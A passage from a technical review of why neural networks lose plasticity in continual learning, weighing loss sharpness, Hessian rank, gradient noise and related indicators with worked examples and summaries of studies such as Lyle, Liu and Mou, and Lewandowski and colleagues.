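Only the trained copy had to fit the Q-learning targets, the largest of which grows about tenfold with a discount factor of 0.9. In the two-weight network, fitting a target y by any method requires a probe sharpness of at least 4y, so raising the target from 1 to 10 raises this minimum from 4 to 40. Part of the trained copy's rise in sharpness may therefore reflect the task more than any bias of gradient descent.

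Output sensitivity can also rise when the targets stay fixed, as it did in Cohen and colleagues' image classifiers. They did not compare that rise with a random walk, so it remains unknown how much of the gap would occur on a fixed task.

### Controls that would separate the causes

The following five controls are proposals. Lyle and colleagues report none of them, and no one appears to have run them since while measuring curvature.

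| Control | How to run it | What a remaining gap would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal displacement | Move the second copy in a random direction until it is as far from the start as the trained copy | Distance as the sole cause |
| One fixed random direction | Match each step length but never change direction | Consistent movement as the sole cause |
| Layer-wise matching | Rescale the noise so that each layer moves as far as under descent | Unequal movement of the layers as the sole cause |
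| Shuffled gradients | Reorder the entries of the gradient within each layer, in the same way at every step | Distance, layer shares and the sizes of individual weight changes, even in combination |
| Stationary task | Train on targets that never change, and give the random walk matching steps | Changing targets as the sole cause |

The shuffled-gradient control would be the most informative. A fixed reordering preserves the angles between steps, so the second copy would follow a path of the same shape and length in a different direction. A fresh reordering at every step would lose the consistent direction. Shuffling individual entries would destroy the low-rank structure that Yang and colleagues describe, but researchers could preserve it by reordering whole rows and columns of each weight matrix instead.

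A test that requires less compute is to take single steps from saved checkpoints, one down the gradient, one up it and many in random directions. After one step, path length equals displacement, so steps matched on one are also matched on the other. If the first-order explanation is right, the downhill and uphill steps should change probe sharpness by nearly equal and opposite amounts, and the random steps should change it very little on average.

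### Earlier experiments with perturbed weights

The earlier work closest to this comparison is *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020), which tests whether random changes can replace the first few hundred steps of training. The main experiments used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Frankle and colleagues trained the network, removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their values from an early step and repeated the process. With 16.8% of the weights left, the sub-networks could match the full network if their weights were reset to values from step 500 or later. Sub-networks reset to their initial weights did worse.

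Frankle and colleagues then perturbed the weights from step 500 or step 2,000 and retrained the sub-networks. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the whole benefit of the early training. They also added Gaussian noise, scaled in each layer to the standard deviation σ of its initial weights. Sub-networks from step 500 tolerated noise of 0.5σ to 1σ before their accuracy fell to the level reached from the original initial weights. Those from step 2,000 were robust to noise up to 1σ and kept part of the benefit at 2σ.

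Across all kinds of perturbation, larger changes generally led to lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000. The size of the change accounted for only about half the variation in accuracy. The exceptions were clearest when Frankle and colleagues combined the signs of the weights from one stage of training with the magnitudes from another. These changes were similar in size but had very different effects on accuracy.

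The results support the idea that the direction of a parameter change matters as well as its size. Each perturbation was a single change, so its size was also its displacement. This avoids one of the main problems with the random-walk comparison. Frankle and colleagues also measured how well the networks went on to learn, which Lyle and colleagues did not do for their two copies. But Frankle and colleagues did not measure how the perturbations affected curvature, and they studied sparse sub-networks that continued to learn the same task.

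In this setting, early gradient descent made the sub-networks easier to train, which is the opposite of losing plasticity. But pre-training on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no improvement over the initial weights, and longer pre-training reduced the accuracy the sub-networks later reached with the correct labels.

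## Sharpness over successive tasks and the speed of new learning

If every task left a network slightly sharper, the effect could add up over hundreds of tasks and explain why plasticity declines gradually. *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness* (Koster and Kukla, 2024) cites Lyle and colleagues as finding such a rise. The random-walk experiment is weaker evidence for it, because the Q-learning targets grew during the run and fitting larger targets requires higher sharpness anyway. Even a real rise across tasks would matter for plasticity only if it slowed new learning, and whether it does depends on the step size and on what the new targets require.

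### Whether sharpness accumulates

In the two-weight network, sharpness cannot accumulate under gradient flow, because C = a² − b² stays constant and every solution for a target y has sharpness √(C² + 4y²). If C is 3 and the target alternates between 1 and −1, sharpness is 3.61 at the end of every task. A task with a target of 3 raises sharpness to 6.71, but it returns to 3.61 when the target goes back to 1.

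Sharpening within a task therefore doesn't imply accumulation across tasks. For sharpness to accumulate, the network has to carry something over, such as growth in weights that several tasks share. Suppose the output on task n is vuₙ, where all tasks share the weight v but each has its own weight uₙ, which starts near zero. The target is always 1. During task n, gradient flow conserves v² − uₙ², so v has to grow whenever a new uₙ grows. At the end of each task, v² − 1/v² equals the value that v² had at its start, which gives these results if v also starts near zero:

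| Tasks finished | v² | Sharpness at the end of the latest task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 4.21 | 4.45 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 14.1 |

All the tasks are equally hard, and a fresh network would end any of them at a sharpness of 2. After many tasks, sharpness grows roughly as √(2n), where n is the number of tasks. With a step size of 0.2, training would reach the stability limit of 10 around the fiftieth task. A real network uses some weights for every task and others for only a few, so it could behave like either example.

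Sharpness can appear to accumulate across tasks if each task ends before training on it has converged. In the balanced run from a = b = 0.1, probe sharpness rises from 0.04 to 4 on a single target. If the target moved between 0.9 and 1.1 every few steps, the same rise would be spread over many tasks and then stop. A plot of sharpness against task number has to continue well past where this rise would stop to show whether sharpness is really accumulating.

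Finite steps usually work against accumulation in the two-weight network, because each one multiplies C by 1 − η²(ab − y)². Suppose the step size is 0.5, C is 3, and the target flips from 1 to −1. The error is now 2, which is large enough that the first step multiplies C by 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. The network then settles at a flatter solution, with a sharpness of 2 instead of 3.61.

This flattening can make later learning worse. The two weights now have equal size and opposite signs, and if the target flips back to 1, gradient descent takes both to zero. The gradient vanishes there, so learning stops even though sharpness is only 1. Gradient noise would move the network off this point. Over many tasks, noise can raise or lower sharpness, depending on how evenly it affects the outputs.

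Few studies have measured sharpness task by task. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and measured sharpness at the end of each, but they report only averages over the tasks, which cannot show a trend. Kalra and colleagues found that progressive sharpening continued throughout the pre-training and mid-training of OLMo-2 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Mid-training is a later stage that uses a different mix of data, so sharpness can apparently keep rising after the data changes. But the step size usually shrinks late in training, which raises the stability limit and could also explain a late rise.

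### Why the stability limit does not carry over

The 2/η limit on sharpness that Cohen and colleagues found applies only to the loss the network is training on, because only that loss produces the swings that push sharpness back down. The curvature of a future task's loss does not affect the steps, so it can rise far above 2/η without causing instability until that task begins.

In the two-weight network with C = 3, the solution for a target of 1 has a sharpness of 3.61. If the target flips to −1, sharpness at the same parameters rises to 5.16, because the part of the Hessian proportional to the error is no longer zero. With a step size of 0.5, the stability limit is 4, so the same point is stable for the old task but unstable for the new one.

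Cross-entropy can hide more curvature because the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, damps the curvature of confident predictions even when they are wrong. If an image is classified with 99% confidence and its label then changes, the factor stays at about 0.01. To learn the new label, the network has to pass through 50% confidence, where the factor is 0.25. If sharpness was 100 before the change and the outputs stayed equally sensitive to the parameters, sharpness would rise to about 2,500 at that point, well above the stability limit of 200 for a step size of 0.01.

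Graldi and colleagues give an example of how much two losses can differ at the same parameters. After each task, they measured curvature on the current task's data and on the combined data from all earlier tasks. In networks whose internal features had changed a lot during training, the average curvature on the earlier tasks was negative, so the parameters could not have been at a minimum of that combined loss. Higher sharpness on the earlier tasks was also associated with more forgetting. They computed the curvature on a single batch and call the results preliminary.

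For language models, Kalra and colleagues introduced relative critical sharpness, which measures the curvature of one loss relative to another. When they fine-tuned models on a mix of mathematics and pre-training data, a larger share of pre-training data lowered this measure, which helped the model stay near its pre-trained solution.

These differences mean that researchers need to measure curvature on the new task itself. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), for instance, examines the Hessian's spectrum at the start of each new task. Research on the edge of stability has mostly used fixed tasks, and *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports finding no earlier study of it outside supervised learning.

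### Abrupt and gradual task changes

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, did follow the largest eigenvalue over a series of tasks. They argue that loss of plasticity is an artifact of the abrupt task changes that most experiments use. Their networks lost plasticity in every series when the tasks changed abruptly and nothing counteracted the loss:

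| Series of tasks | Network | Result with abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|
| New random labels for 5,120 MNIST images | Four-layer fully connected network | Training accuracy falls from 100% to chance after 50 tasks |
| New random labels for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images | 18-layer image classifier | Training accuracy declines |
| New random pairs of input and output text | One block of T5-small, a pre-trained language model | Training BLEU-2, a measure of overlap with the correct text, declines |
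| New arrangements of the pixels in EMNIST images of handwritten characters | Four-layer fully connected network | Test accuracy falls by about 10% over 100 tasks |
| New letter ciphers | T5-small | Test BLEU-2 falls to 20% after 50 tasks |

To make the changes gradual, Liu and Mou inserted 50 intermediate stages between tasks. For random labels, the target shifts gradually from the old label to equal probabilities for all classes, then to the new label. With ten classes, the old label has a target probability of 55% a quarter of the way through, and each other class has 5%. For rearranged pixels, they averaged the old and new images, gradually giving the new one more weight. Where old and new examples do not correspond, they trained on a mixture of both datasets and gradually raised the share of new data.

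Gradual changes largely preserved plasticity. On the random MNIST labels, accuracy dropped markedly after about 20 abrupt tasks. Adding a single intermediate stage reduced the decline, and 50 stages kept accuracy nearly perfect, though the main MNIST experiment still showed a small loss after task 35. In the cipher tasks, the decline under abrupt changes began after 12 tasks, and finer transitions again helped more. Standard remedies worked less consistently. For example, penalizing large weights kept the image classifier's accuracy near perfect but did not help the fully connected network.

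The largest eigenvalue stayed lower when tasks changed gradually, and finer transitions lowered it further. Liu and Mou plot these results but do not give the values in the text. They describe the quantity as the largest eigenvalue of "the weight matrices" in the main text, but as that of the Hessian in the appendix. Only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is sharpness. In the appendix, they also state that they measured it after each task transition, so the appendix is the better guide if both descriptions refer to the same calculation.

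Lower sharpness may not be why the network kept its plasticity, because finer transitions also left fewer units inactive and let the network's internal features change more between tasks. Fading the labels also partly erases the old task before the new one begins, since halfway through each transition the network has to give the same output for every image.

A possible simpler explanation is that gradual changes keep Adam from taking oversized steps. Liu and Mou used Adam in all their experiments. In the companion experiment by Lyle and colleagues, default Adam collapsed when new random labels made the gradient jump. Gradual changes avoid this jump. Plain gradient descent on the two-weight network gives the opposite result for sharpness, because an abrupt change of target makes the solution flatter, while a very gradual one leaves C unchanged. A test with plain gradient descent, or with Adam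 adjusted for sudden changes, would show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding Adam's oversized steps.

Abrupt changes in the data cannot be the only cause of plasticity loss, since the models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* lost plasticity even when trained on a constant mix of data.

### The theorem on gradual change

Liu and Mou also prove that plain gradient descent can follow a minimum that moves slowly. If f is the old loss, they assume that the new loss is

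g(x) = f(Wx)

where x is the list of parameters and W is a matrix close to the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The old minimum x* then moves to W⁻¹x*. They also assume that the old loss has a maximum curvature β and curves upward in every direction within a distance r of its minimum. If training gets slightly closer than c to the old minimum before the change, where c is less than r, the theorem allows

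‖I − W‖ ≤ (r − c)/(2(r − c) + ‖x*‖)

Gradient descent converges to the new minimum if the step size is also at most 1/β, with a stricter limit for parameters near the boundary of the region. The same argument then applies to the next change. For r = 1, c = 0.5 and a minimum 10 units from the origin, the bound is 0.5/11, so W may stretch any direction by up to about 4.5%.

The theorem's assumptions exclude much of what could go wrong. Because g is f with its parameters transformed, the theorem assumes that a solution as good as the old one always exists nearby. Giving every image a new random label does not necessarily change the loss in this way. The theorem also requires the loss to curve upward in every direction, but real networks have many directions with almost no curvature. Liu and Mou acknowledge that the smoothness and convexity assumptions may not hold for all real tasks.

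Even where the theorem applies, it does not rule out sharpness building up over successive tasks. A stretch of 4.5% raises curvature in that direction by about 9%. If 50 such changes all stretched the same direction, curvature there would grow about 85-fold, and the allowed step size would shrink accordingly. The theorem explains how gradient descent can keep up with a gradually changing task, but not why sharpness stayed lower in the experiments.

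### How sharpness slows learning

A steep direction limits the step size, which slows learning in flat directions. On a quadratic surface with curvatures 100 and 1, a step size of 0.019 needs about 240 steps to reduce the error in the flat direction by a factor of 100. With curvatures 10 and 1, the step size can be 0.19, and the same reduction takes about 22 steps. In the steep direction, each step multiplies the error by −0.9 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the flat direction.

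This comparison assumes a step size tuned to the surface. If the step size stays at 0.019, the flat direction needs 240 steps whether the larger curvature is 10 or 100. At a fixed step size, higher sharpness does not slow learning on a quadratic until the largest curvature nears the stability limit, and before that it can speed up learning in the steep direction. Lyle and colleagues used the same optimizer for their probe tasks as for the main training, so a higher ratio between the curvatures would not by itself explain slower learning in their networks.

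Overshooting can slow learning on a new task, and the risk is greatest just after the switch. Large errors then produce large gradients and long steps, and the new loss may curve too steeply for the learning rate. The resulting swings usually push the parameters toward a flatter region before training diverges, but the loss can rise in the meantime, and the network needs extra steps to recover.

Gradient interference can slow learning even without overshooting. Consider a linear model with two examples, each with a loss of half its squared error. The gradients of the two outputs have length 1 and a cosine of ρ between them, which makes the two non-zero curvatures 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. At a step size of 0.5, the number of steps needed to shrink the error a hundredfold depends on the new targets:

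| Alignment of output gradients | Curvatures | Both outputs must rise equally | One must rise and the other fall equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1 and 1 | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| ρ = 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 2 steps | 90 steps |

Greater alignment nearly doubles sharpness in this case. It speeds up learning when both outputs need the same change, because a step that improves one output also improves the other. When the outputs need opposite changes, the gradients of the two losses have a cosine of −0.9, and most of the progress on each example cancels out. Arbitrary new targets often require opposite changes for similar inputs, so networks with strongly aligned output gradients should learn such targets slowly.

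Agents that Lyle and colleagues trained on Atari games show a related pattern. In the game Freeway, agents learn to play well with some random seeds and never improve with others. The gradients of different examples started out nearly parallel, and they became fairly independent of one another only in the runs that made progress. It is unclear whether the parallel gradients prevented learning or resulted from the lack of it.

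### Learning curves on new targets

After simple statistics such as the size of the weights had failed to explain plasticity loss consistently, Lyle and colleagues looked at how the loss fell while networks learned new targets. They wanted to know whether the networks got stuck in bad minima or had trouble moving across the loss surface. A network stuck in a bad minimum would stop improving early, at a high loss, while one that had trouble moving would keep improving, but more slowly.

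The published curves come from a convolutional network trained by Q-learning on a decision problem like the one in the random-walk experiment, but with CIFAR-10 images. Copies of the network from different points in training then learned a new set of arbitrary targets. Copies from early in training reached a low loss quickly, while later copies improved more slowly and erratically but did not plateau at a higher loss.

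Lyle and colleagues found that when the networks learned from mini-batches, the batches increasingly interfered with each other, so a step that helped on one batch could raise the loss on another. Sometimes a step also raised the loss on the same batch that had supplied the gradient, which interference between batches cannot explain. A short enough step down a batch's gradient always lowers the loss on that batch, so the step must have been too long for the local surface. This is good evidence of overshooting, although the published curves do not show sharpness at the same points.

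The results are evidence against bad minima as the cause of plasticity loss in this network. A plateau would have been harder to interpret, since steep curvature can produce one without a bad minimum. For example, on a quadratic with curvatures 10,000 and 1, the step size has to stay below 0.0002, and after 2,000 steps at 0.00019 almost half of the loss in the flat direction remains. The later copies kept improving slowly instead of reaching a plateau, but this doesn't prove that they would eventually have reached the same loss as the early ones. Longer training would test this, and smaller steps would show how much of the irregularity came from overshooting.

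Liu and Mou prefer the other explanation, suggesting that after an abrupt change, parameters from the old task may get trapped in a poor local minimum of the new loss. Their fully connected network fell to chance accuracy on random MNIST labels, which looks like getting trapped. But a network whose units have become inactive can also stop learning because its gradients vanish, much as the two-weight network does when both weights reach zero. That point is a saddle, not a minimum, because the loss falls if both weights move away from zero in the right direction. The two studies may therefore describe different failures, one gradual and one close to a complete collapse.

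Slow learning can also come from a weak training signal. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) study language models that learn from a long sequence of updates. The weight matrix w of the model's output layer, or readout, also carries the training signal g back from the outputs to the earlier layers, where its strength is ‖wᵀg‖. If this strength halves and nothing else changes, one step of plain gradient descent on the earlier layers lowers the loss by only about a quarter as much.

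Ren and colleagues found that this transmission weakened during long training as the models became less able to learn. Restoring the readout recovered part of the lost ability, and it helped more where transmission had weakened more. A weak signal should make learning slow but smooth, because it shortens the steps. The erratic curves in Lyle and colleagues' study are more consistent with overshooting and interference, so the two studies probably found different causes of slow learning.

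## Whether sharpness or lost curvature directions explains lost plasticity

Before turning to the loss surface, Lyle and colleagues tested four simpler explanations of lost plasticity: large weights, low-rank weight matrices, low-rank features and inactive units. None explained it consistently. Sharpness was never tested in the same way, and later researchers proposed a different property of the Hessian as the explanation, the number of directions in which the loss has non-negligible curvature. The same change in the Hessian's spectrum can fit both explanations, even though one attributes lost plasticity to too much curvature and the other to too little.

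### The test of rival causes

Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents by Q-learning on small decision problems built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, varying the rewards, the optimizer and the random seed. They regularly measured the four statistics and each agent's plasticity on new targets. They assumed that a cause of lost plasticity should correlate with plasticity in the same direction whatever else changes.

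All four correlations changed sign between problems. Larger weights correlated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but slightly less on MNIST. The sign for weight rank also depended on the images, while the signs for feature rank and inactive units depended on the problem's reward function. All the correlations were weak, and many problems showed none.

A quantity can cause plasticity loss even if its correlation with plasticity reverses between settings, so Lyle and colleagues go too far in ruling out such quantities as causes. Suppose large weights and inactive units both harm plasticity, but in one set of problems the agents with larger weights happen to have fewer inactive units. Large weights could then correlate with better plasticity in those problems. The reversals do show that none of the four statistics explains plasticity loss by itself in every setting.

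The evidence for sharpness came from the random-walk experiment and the learning curves, neither of which compared sharpness with plasticity across many settings. Logging sharpness in the same 128 agents would have allowed a direct comparison with the other explanations, and the correlation between sharpness and plasticity might have changed sign too.

The closest thing to such a comparison is by Lyle and colleagues, who computed Hessian spectra for agents on 57 Atari games and saw no obvious correlation between the spectrum and the agent's performance. They used one seed per game, although they had found that gradient structure could vary between seeds. Game score is also a poor measure of plasticity, since an agent can play badly because it never discovers the rewards. They also report that many of the games where a normalization method helped most had nearly parallel gradients or an ill-conditioned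 Hessian, which is in tension with the null result but doesn't strictly contradict it. The Atari spectra are weak evidence against the sharpness account and provide no clear support for it.

### Counting the directions of curvature

Lewandowski and colleagues object that sharpness describes only one direction. They propose that networks lose plasticity when the loss surface of each new task has fewer directions of curvature than the last, and they count these directions with the effective rank. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of the Hessian, which are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, the effective rank is the smallest j for which

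(σ₁ + … + σⱼ) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) > 0.99

For singular values of 60, 30, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 90% of the total and the first three 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3. Lewandowski and colleagues measure the effective rank at the start of each task, before any training on the new data.

They do not compute the Hessian itself. They take the gradients gᵢ of the loss on m individual examples and use the sum of their outer products:

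Ĥ = Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the much smaller m × m matrix of inner products between the gradients. The smaller matrix is the matrix of gradient similarities from the random-walk experiment, except that the inner products aren't divided by the gradients' lengths. Neither matrix can have a rank above m, so Lewandowski and colleagues report the effective rank as a share of the maximum and look only at how it changes.

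The approximation can weight examples very differently from the Hessian. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, where the network gives the labelled class probability q, the outer product weights an example by (1 − q)², whereas the sensitivity part of the Hessian weights it by q(1 − q). Suppose q is 0.99 for every image and then some labels change. For an image with a changed label, q drops to 0.01, and the two weights are 0.98 and 0.0099. For an image that kept its label, they are 0.0001 and 0.0099. The outer product therefore weights a relabelled image almost 10,000 times as heavily as an unchanged one, while the sensitivity part of the Hessian weights them equally.

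Lewandowski and colleagues checked the approximation on a network with about 3,600 parameters, small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The approximate and exact relative ranks agreed closely over the first few tasks, while the network was losing plasticity. The agreement then worsened, but the approximation still followed the overall trend.

### Four activation functions

To test earlier explanations, they trained networks on 1,280 MNIST images whose labels they reshuffled for every task. The networks differed only in their activation function: ReLU; leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero; tanh, which flattens at both ends; and the identity, which makes the whole network linear. Each task lasted 200 passes through the data, and they averaged the results over 30 runs.

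The ReLU and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity, and their error eventually exceeded that of the linear network. The tanh and linear networks kept learning. This gave a counterexample to each of four explanations:

| Proposed cause | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Updates shrink | The leaky ReLU network lost plasticity while its updates grew |
| Units become dormant | The leaky ReLU network lost plasticity without the predicted rise in dormancy |
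| Features lose rank | The tanh network's feature rank fell, but it kept learning |
| Weights grow | The linear network's weights kept growing, but it kept learning |

Lewandowski and colleagues also trained the leaky ReLU network with a penalty that kept its features at high rank. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, both its feature rank and its error rose.

The effective Hessian rank matched the loss of plasticity better. When the experiment continued for more tasks, the tanh network eventually lost plasticity too. Its Hessian rank fell at the same time, while its feature rank stayed constant. With 51,200 images instead of 1,280, all three nonlinear networks lost plasticity and their Hessian rank fell. The linear network could no longer fit the labels, and its error was high but constant. Hessian rank also tended to fall when networks lost plasticity on rearranged MNIST pixels, random CIFAR-10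 labels and 500 successive two-class ImageNet tasks.

The tanh run is the most persuasive of these results because a single network first kept its plasticity and then lost it, and its Hessian rank followed the same pattern. But all the evidence is correlational, and Lewandowski and colleagues say they do not know what makes networks lose directions of curvature. They also did not measure sharpness in these runs, so the experiments cannot show that rank predicts plasticity better than sharpness does.

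### Curvature and a limited number of steps

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* supplies a reason why missing directions would matter. It analyzes a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer's weights train. For each input, the model also fixes which units are on and which are off. With these gates frozen, the outputs are linear in the trained weights, and the squared loss is exactly quadratic. If r is the list of errors on all training examples, one step of gradient descent gives

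rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηG)rₖ, where G = JJᵀ

J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the trained weights. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, K steps multiply the error by (1 − ηλ)ᴷ. To shrink the error to a fraction γ of its initial size or less, the eigenvalue must be at least

ε = (1 − γ^(1/K))/η ≈ −ln(γ)/(ηK)

The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues at or above this threshold. For example, with a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, reducing the error in a direction to 1% of its initial value requires an eigenvalue of at least 0.46. With twice as many steps, 0.23 is enough. Spectral collapse means most eigenvalues have fallen below the threshold, so the network can make fast progress in only a few directions.

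A necessary condition for fitting the task follows. Call a direction slow if its eigenvalue is below ε, and let s be the length of the part of the initial error that lies in slow directions. At least γs of it remains after K steps. If success means bringing the loss, ½‖r‖², down to v or less, then success requires

γs ≤ √(2v)

How much this excludes depends on γ. In the same example, γ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.069. If the whole initial error lies in directions below that threshold, at least half its length and a quarter of the loss must remain after 1,000 steps. But the paper's experiment with the linearized network uses γ = 0.001, so the theorem guarantees only that a millionth of the loss remains. That rules out almost nothing, so the evidence that the ε-rank is a useful indicator in that experiment has to come from the data.

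The condition also depends on whether the new task's error lies within the network's fast directions. A network with only three fast directions can therefore learn a task that a network with hundreds fails to learn.

### What the frozen-gate model leaves out

In the frozen-gate model with squared loss, G does not change during training, so the model cannot explain how a spectrum collapses. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* acknowledges this and switches to cross-entropy, where the predicted probabilities weight the entries of G. For two classes, the weighting factor is p(1 − p), which damps the curvature of confident predictions.

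The researchers trained a linearized network with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST images, rearranging the pixels for each task. Training accuracy rose and fell with the ε-rank of the weighted matrix, while the ε-rank of the unweighted matrix stayed roughly flat. The weighted rank in this network therefore appears to have collapsed mainly because the weighting changed as predictions grew more confident, not because the output gradients became less diverse. This makes the low rank harder to interpret. A confident, wrong prediction has little curvature but a strong gradient, so a network with a low weighted rank can still start correcting its mistakes quickly.

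They also prove that, in infinitely wide networks with frozen gates, rearranging the pixels leaves the expected G unchanged. A new arrangement is therefore no harder in itself than the old one, so any decline must come from how earlier training changed the network.

The theory also assumes that the step size times the largest eigenvalue of G is at most 1, so gradient descent never overshoots. The model therefore covers slow learning in flat directions but not instability in steep ones, although overshooting is the most likely reason for the erratic learning curves that Lyle and colleagues report.

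### Spectral collapse in ordinary networks

The same researchers measured spectra in ordinary nonlinear networks with the Lanczos method from the random-walk experiment, using 2,000 examples at the start of a task. They used four series of tasks:

| Series | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST with rearranged pixels | 800 | 5 |
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | 2,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, with five more classes each time | 20 | 5 |
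| A simulated walking robot | Ground friction changes every 2 million steps | 5 |

Under standard training, plasticity declined in all four. On ImageNet, the spectrum had a broad bulk of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated eigenvalues were well separated from zero. Networks with a larger share of eigenvalues above 0.03 at the start of a task generally reached higher test accuracy on it. When several remedies with quite different designs preserved plasticity, they all kept the bulk wide.

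*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* shows spectra from an ImageNet run in which one method that usually failed apparently kept its plasticity. According to the text, that method's spectrum also stayed wide, so the spectrum would have tracked the run's outcome rather than the method used. This observation is useful, but it comes from a single run, and the caption beside the spectra still lists the method among the failures.

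The correlation was less clear on CIFAR-100, though it was clearer over the first ten tasks alone. By the last task, the network has already been trained on 95 of the 100 classes, so the start of that task is much like the end of the previous one, when the Hessian normally has low rank. Low rank at the start of a task is therefore a bad sign only if the network still has a lot to learn.

Despite its title, the paper describes its causal claim as empirical. Its remedy widened the spectrum and preserved plasticity, which is better evidence than a correlation. However, the remedy works by changing the network's weights and features, and either change could affect learning in ways unrelated to the Hessian's rank.

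### Counterexamples to sharpness and rank

*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* compares pairs of networks in which an indicator behaves similarly but the outcomes differ. The networks had two layers and a hidden width of 256, and used Adam to learn 40 sets of random labels for the same 21,000 MNIST images, with three seeds per setting.

The pair that tests sharpness used leaky ReLU units, which multiplied negative values by 0.7 in one network and 0.3 in the other. Sharpness rose in both, but accuracy collapsed only in the network with 0.7. In the pair that tests rank, the first network had a penalty on large weights, and the second had a penalty on weights whose distribution had drifted from the initial one. Both networks kept a similarly high and stable Hessian rank, but the first fell to about 10% accuracy, which is chance with ten classes, while the second stayed at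 about 65%.

So sharpness can rise without destroying plasticity, and a network can lose plasticity without a measured fall in rank. Neither example rules out an effect of curvature. The paper doesn't give the sharpness values in its text, and two rising sharpness curves can lie on opposite sides of a stability limit. Under Adam, the raw eigenvalue also gives little information about where that limit is.

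Another problem is that the researchers estimated rank from the gradients of 100 examples, so the estimate could not exceed 100. If the true rank fell from 5,000 to 500, the estimate could stay near 100. In other runs with a penalty on large weights, the rank did collapse under ordinary training, so the dissociation depends on the settings.

### Gradient noise and volatile sharpness

In place of a single indicator, *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* proposes two signals, each compared with the size of Adam's steps. One is gradient noise. If g is the true gradient, σ² the variance of single-example gradients, B the batch size and L a bound on the curvature, a step lowers the expected loss when

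η < (2/L) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + σ²/B)

Without noise, the step size limit is 2/L. When the noise in a batch, σ²/B, is nine times the squared length of the gradient, the limit is ten times lower. A network can therefore become untrainable even if its sharpness stays constant, because its true gradient shrinks relative to the noise.

The other signal is how much sharpness fluctuates, because a step that is safe at one moment can overshoot at the next if the curvature has jumped. The researchers multiply sharpness by Adam's typical step size, track the mean μ and variance s² of the result, and define volatility as s²/μ. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation s grows from 0.1 to 1, volatility rises from 0.01 to 1, and the method's estimate of the safe step size falls a hundredfold.

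In the network with a penalty on large weights, volatility rose before accuracy collapsed. Adam's effective steps also grew over the series of tasks, bringing them closer to both limits. The two signals combined predicted drops in accuracy better than either one alone. But the researchers rescaled their predicted curves to the range of the actual accuracy, so the comparison tests the timing of the drops and not their size. Mainly the first layer's steps exceeded the combined limit, while deeper layers often stayed well within it. The derivation of the volatility limit also counts the step size twice, since the rescaled sharpness already includes it. The limit is better treated as a warning sign than as a true boundary of stability.

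Both signals are compatible with the sharpness account. Each concerns conditions under which a given step is too long for the loss surface, and high average sharpness is only one of them.

### High rank without any learning

Wang and colleagues prove that high rank does not guarantee that a network can learn. Their regression example has n inputs and a two-layer ReLU network whose output weights are all zero. The hidden units respond to the first n − 2 inputs, each in a separate direction, and not at all to the last two. The targets are 0 for the first n − 2 inputs, 1 for the next and −1 for the last. With 100 inputs, the features have an effective rank of 98, and so does the matrix G by the 99% measure they apply to it. Yet gradient descent cannot reduce the loss at all, because the network's only errors are on the last two inputs, and no gradient from those inputs reaches the weights. A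 wide enough, randomly initialized network would probably remove almost all the loss in a single step. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for classification, but there the gradients cancel only when averaged over all examples.

The theorems cover feature rank and the rank of G, but not the rank of the Hessian. In the regression example, however, the Hessian's rank is also misleadingly high if the inactive weights are slightly negative. The part of the Hessian proportional to the errors is then zero, and the remaining part has the same 98 non-zero eigenvalues as G, up to a constant factor. The approximation from gradient outer products has rank zero because every example's gradient is zero, so it correctly indicates the problem. It depends on the targets through the errors, which helps in this case but distorts the result in others.

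The example is consistent with the ε-rank condition because all of the new task's error lies in the two missing directions. But it shows that counting directions is not enough.

To see how often such failures matter in practice, Wang and colleagues saved many checkpoints while training networks on series of tasks. They then measured how often each indicator correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would reduce its loss on a held-out task by a larger fraction. Random guessing would be right half the time.

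| Indicator | Slowly changing regression, 1 step | Slowly changing regression, 100 steps | Rearranged MNIST, 1 step | Rearranged MNIST, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian rank | 73% | 75% | 82% | 72% |
| Effective feature rank | 70% | 70% | 86% | 87% |
| Share of active units | 67% | 68% | 35% | 39% |
| Optimization readiness | 99% | 98% | 91% | 90% |

Hessian rank has predictive value, but on MNIST it was a worse predictor than feature rank, which Lewandowski and colleagues had rejected. The MNIST figures for Hessian rank use their outer-product approximation, while the regression network was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The comparison did not include sharpness.

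Optimization readiness, which Wang and colleagues propose, combines the strength and reliability of the gradient:

OR = (‖g‖²/L) · ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V)

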